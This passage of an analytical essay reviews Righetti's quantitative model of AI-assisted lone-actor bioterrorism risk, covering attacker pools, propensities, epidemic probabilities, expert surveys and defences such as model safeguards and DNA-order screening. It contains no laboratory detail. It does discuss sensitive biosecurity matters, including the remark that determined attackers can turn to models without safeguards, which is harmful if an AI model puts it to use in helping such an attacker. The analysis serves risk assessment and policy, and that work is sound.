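With the values in the table, the calculation without AI is:

biologists: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.0059 attacks a year

science graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million ≈ 0.0016

everyone else: 200 million × 0.0005 × 0.26 × 0.01 per million ≈ 0.0003

The total is about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. If one in five starts an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15 per cent. If AI is past both thresholds, the same calculation gives one attack every 18 years and a 1.1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic.

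Righetti ran 100,000 simulations that drew each number at random from its range.

| | Without AI help (90% range) | With AI past both thresholds (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Capable pool | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The 14,000 is an average over many possible years, and in about 99 out of 100 of them nobody would die in such an epidemic. If AI also helped people find viruses as dangerous as the one that causes Covid-19, the yearly chance would rise only a little further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths would rise to about 52,000.

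One row in Righetti's summary tables is mislabelled, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce these results. The row is labelled as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", with 67 per cent for biologists and about 30 per cent for the others, but a more detailed table shows that these are the shares who would succeed. Taking the label literally would give nearly the same total risk, but would attribute most of today's danger to science graduates instead of biologists.

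Even with the right row, multiplying the central values doesn't exactly reproduce the published results, which appear to be the medians, or middle values, of the simulations. When quantities are lopsided, the median of their total can differ from the sum of their medians. Suppose two groups act independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of making one attack per century and a 30 per cent chance of making ten. The median for each group is one. But the chance that both make only one attack is 49 per cent, so the median for their total is eleven rather than two.

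The central values also mix different measures. The 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is an average, and the median for the same range is about one million. Multiplying the 0.15 per cent chance by the average gives 3,750 deaths a year, while using the median gives 1,500. Righetti's figure of 2,000 lies between the two.

"Expected deaths" normally means an average, which, unlike a median, gives full weight to the worst cases. If the simulated results roughly follow a log-normal curve, as their ranges suggest, the averages are about four times the published medians, or 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it.

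### A larger pool against a lower propensity

The hopeful argument is that people may become gentler as their tools become more dangerous. In the model, the capable pool grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, so its members' average propensity to attempt an attack would have to fall to about one-eleventh to keep the risk the same. At Righetti's rates, that means a fall from about one attempt a year per 12 million capable people to one per 130 million. Europe's murder rate took roughly three centuries to fall that far, and most of the decline was in killings that arose from quarrels between men.

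In the model, the risk rises sevenfold instead of elevenfold because the people who join the pool are less inclined to attack than those already in it, though the newcomers still account for most of the total risk.

| Share of expected attacks | Without AI help | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained biologists | 76% | 21% |
| Science graduates | 20% | 61% |
| Everyone else | 3% | 18% |

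Much therefore depends on whether biologists are more inclined to attack than other people. Righetti thinks they are, because they are more aware that such weapons are possible and more likely to succeed, which makes an attempt more attractive. Amodei assumes they are less inclined, because a trained virologist has too much to lose. Four of the model's reviewers expected people with technical degrees to be harder to radicalise, and two expected them to be easier.

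If all three groups were equally inclined to attack, the risk would rise in proportion to the pool, about elevenfold. If Amodei is right, it would rise by more.

Righetti's reasoning also points to a larger increase in science graduates' propensity to try than he allows for. He doubles it on the assumption that people are more willing to try when they are likely to succeed. Even then, he assumes the graduates try at only a fifth of the biologists' rate, although AI would raise their laboratory success rate from 1 per cent to 11, more than half of the biologists' current rate. Without any increase in propensity, the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1.

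### Changing the assumptions

The next table repeats the simple multiplication with different inputs. Its death tolls use the average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, so they are about twice Righetti's medians.

| Assumption | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Average deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.15% | 1.1% | 28,000 |
| Propensity ten times lower for everyone | 0.015% | 0.11% | 2,800 |
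| Propensity ten times lower for all but biologists | 0.12% | 0.32% | 8,100 |
| One epidemic in a hundred kills a billion people | 0.15% | 1.1% | 140,000 |
| AI lets half of all biologists and science graduates, and a tenth of everyone else, make the virus | 0.15% | 5% | 140,000 |

Lowering everyone's propensity changes the level of risk the most, but AI still raises the risk about sevenfold, from a lower starting point. AI's effect disappears only if propensity falls as access spreads, or if the newcomers are far less dangerous than the biologists. The third row comes closest to this and fits the recorded cases best, and there AI raises the risk less than threefold.

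Righetti's curve implies that only about one epidemic in 2,000 kills more than 100 million people, but natural epidemics may have a heavier tail. A heavier tail would multiply expected deaths by five without changing the chance of an epidemic. Righetti found that most published estimates put the average toll between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, or between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. The few largest events matter as much for epidemics as they do for wars.

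The scenario in the last row has about as many expected deaths, and it also makes an epidemic likely within a generation. Nearly eight million people would be able to attack. If the release of one model gave them all that ability within a few months, police and health agencies would have little time to learn from the first attempts.

When changes happen together, their effects multiply. In Righetti's own tests, raising only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10 per cent, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their propensity, to one per million, left them below 33,000. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000 a year. Something like this could happen if a well-publicised attack inspired imitators while AI was making the laboratory work easier.

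### How far to trust the numbers

Six biosecurity specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was lower than Righetti's and rose from 0.1 per cent a year (0.01 to 1) to 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3). Their expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). Taken separately, the specialists expected the pool of capable people to grow from 75,000 to 350,000. By their estimates, a fall in propensity of slightly less than fivefold would cancel that growth.

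The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers. A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, avoids this problem. It asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain abilities. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, which may explain the higher starting point. The fivefold rise is close to the sixfold rise from Righetti's reviewers. However, the forecasters misjudged the timing. They expected these abilities no earlier than 2030, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a post announcing the results, reports that AI already had some of them.

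Some critics reject this way of estimating terrorism risk. The method was designed for machines such as reactors, whose parts fail at fairly steady rates. Gerald Brown and Louis Cox, whom Righetti cites, argue that terrorists are different because they study their options and respond to defences, often with information that the defender lacks. Brown and Cox conclude that even an expert with excellent judgement would assign the wrong probabilities, and they prefer decisions that work well across a wide range of probabilities.

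The field's record gives them some support. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. In a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. A single five-year period can't show whether such a forecast was right, and a forecast of 1 per cent a year is even harder to check. One of Righetti's reviewers complained, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

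Others doubt the link between AI and attacks more than they doubt the mathematics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. Righetti's model includes the other parts, but modelling them doesn't strengthen the evidence for them.

The critics are right that 1 per cent a year is a rough guess, and Righetti presents it as one. But governments and companies have to decide how much protection to pay for, and they rely on a number even if they refuse to state it. Publishing the calculation at least lets other people find mistakes like the one about presidents.

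### Which attacker to plan for

A company that releases an AI model has to decide which users to worry about, and for most harms these are ordinary users. If a chatbot gives poor medical advice, for example, most of the damage will come from its answers to everyday questions asked by millions of people.

When one successful attack could do more damage than all ordinary misuse combined, the one person in a million who is inclined to attempt it deserves more attention than the typical user. With AI past both thresholds, the model gives an expected 0.056 attacks a year. If each killed five people, they would add about 0.3 deaths a year, too few to affect a company's plans. But a virus release has a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average, so the expected toll is 500,000 deaths per attack.

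The lone novice isn't the only person to plan for. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, of a British think tank, as saying the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and terrorist groups. Righetti leaves both out, so his figures are a lower limit on the total biological risk. He chose lone actors because AI has the most to add for people who can't succeed today. By his own numbers, a trained biologist is still the person to watch until AI passes the thresholds.

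### Quiet years after a jump in capability

If AI passed the thresholds tomorrow, several years would probably go by without an attack. The model gives a 75 per cent chance of no attack in five years and a 57 per cent chance of none in ten. At the old rate, the chance of none in ten years would be 93 per cent. Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the old rate over the new one by a factor of only 1.6. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about sixty years, by which time the AI in question would be long out of date. Years without an attack before the jump are even weaker evidence, because the relevant pool of people was then a tenth of the size.

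Failed attempts would reveal a change much sooner than successful releases. If the model's propensities hold for everyone in each group, there would be about five serious attempts a year worldwide once AI has passed the thresholds, and nearly a hundred for every successful release. If the number of attempts that police discover doubled, the increase could show up within a few years. Governments would have to collect and share these cases, and many foiled plots never reach a public database.

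For computer crime, by contrast, there is a huge sample of successful and failed attacks to learn from, as the biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis told Transformer. Defenders can see within months whether AI is making attacks more common, and they can correct a bad forecast.

Cyberattacks are also usually easier to recover from than epidemics. After most attacks, a company can restore its systems from backups and fix the vulnerability, and one software update can protect thousands of other organisations within days. Stolen data can't be taken back, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid may kill people, but the damage doesn't usually keep growing by itself as an epidemic does. A society can therefore rely partly on learning from its failures to deal with computer crime, but the first failure to prevent an epidemic could account for most of the harm.

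### What defences change

Each defence works on particular numbers in the model.

| Defence | What it lowers |
|---|---|
| AI models that refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring of users | Laboratory and operational success |
| Checks on DNA orders and customers | Operational success |
| Police work and tip-offs | Operational success, and perhaps propensity |
| Early detection, masks and clean indoor air | Chance of an epidemic, and deaths |
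| Faster vaccines and treatments | Deaths |

Because the yearly chance of an epidemic is the product of several numbers, moderate defences can together reduce it a lot. Suppose safeguards on AI models stopped nine in ten of the people who could make the virus only with AI's help. The chance would fall from 1.1 per cent to about 0.28 per cent. If checks on DNA orders then stopped half of the remaining attackers, it would fall to 0.14 per cent, slightly below the level without AI.

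According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts in the larger survey similarly expected safeguards and mandatory DNA screening together to bring the risk back close to its starting level.

The figure of nine in ten is the weak point. The safeguards in the survey included a rule that the most capable models must be closed, so nobody outside the company can download and alter them. Without that rule, a determined attacker can look for a model with no safeguards, so a measure that stops nine in ten curious users may stop far fewer attackers. If it stopped only half of attackers, the yearly chance would be about 0.66 per cent, or 0.33 per cent with DNA checks.

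Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which AI model the attacker used, so it is a valuable second barrier. American policy on screening has stalled. Transformer reports that a 2023 executive order would have made federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen their orders. President Trump rescinded it and ordered a broader replacement, but the deadline passed without one. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes also requiring companies to verify their customers and report those who fail the checks, which would help governments stop attempts and count the failed ones.

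AI can also help defenders, for example by spotting suspicious orders, detecting an outbreak early or designing a vaccine. Halving both the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does would cut expected deaths by three-quarters. Neither number depends on who the attacker is, so this reduction doesn't depend on the estimate of propensity, the least certain part of the model. Better detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines would be worth having even if nobody ever attempted an attack, because they would also save lives in natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.
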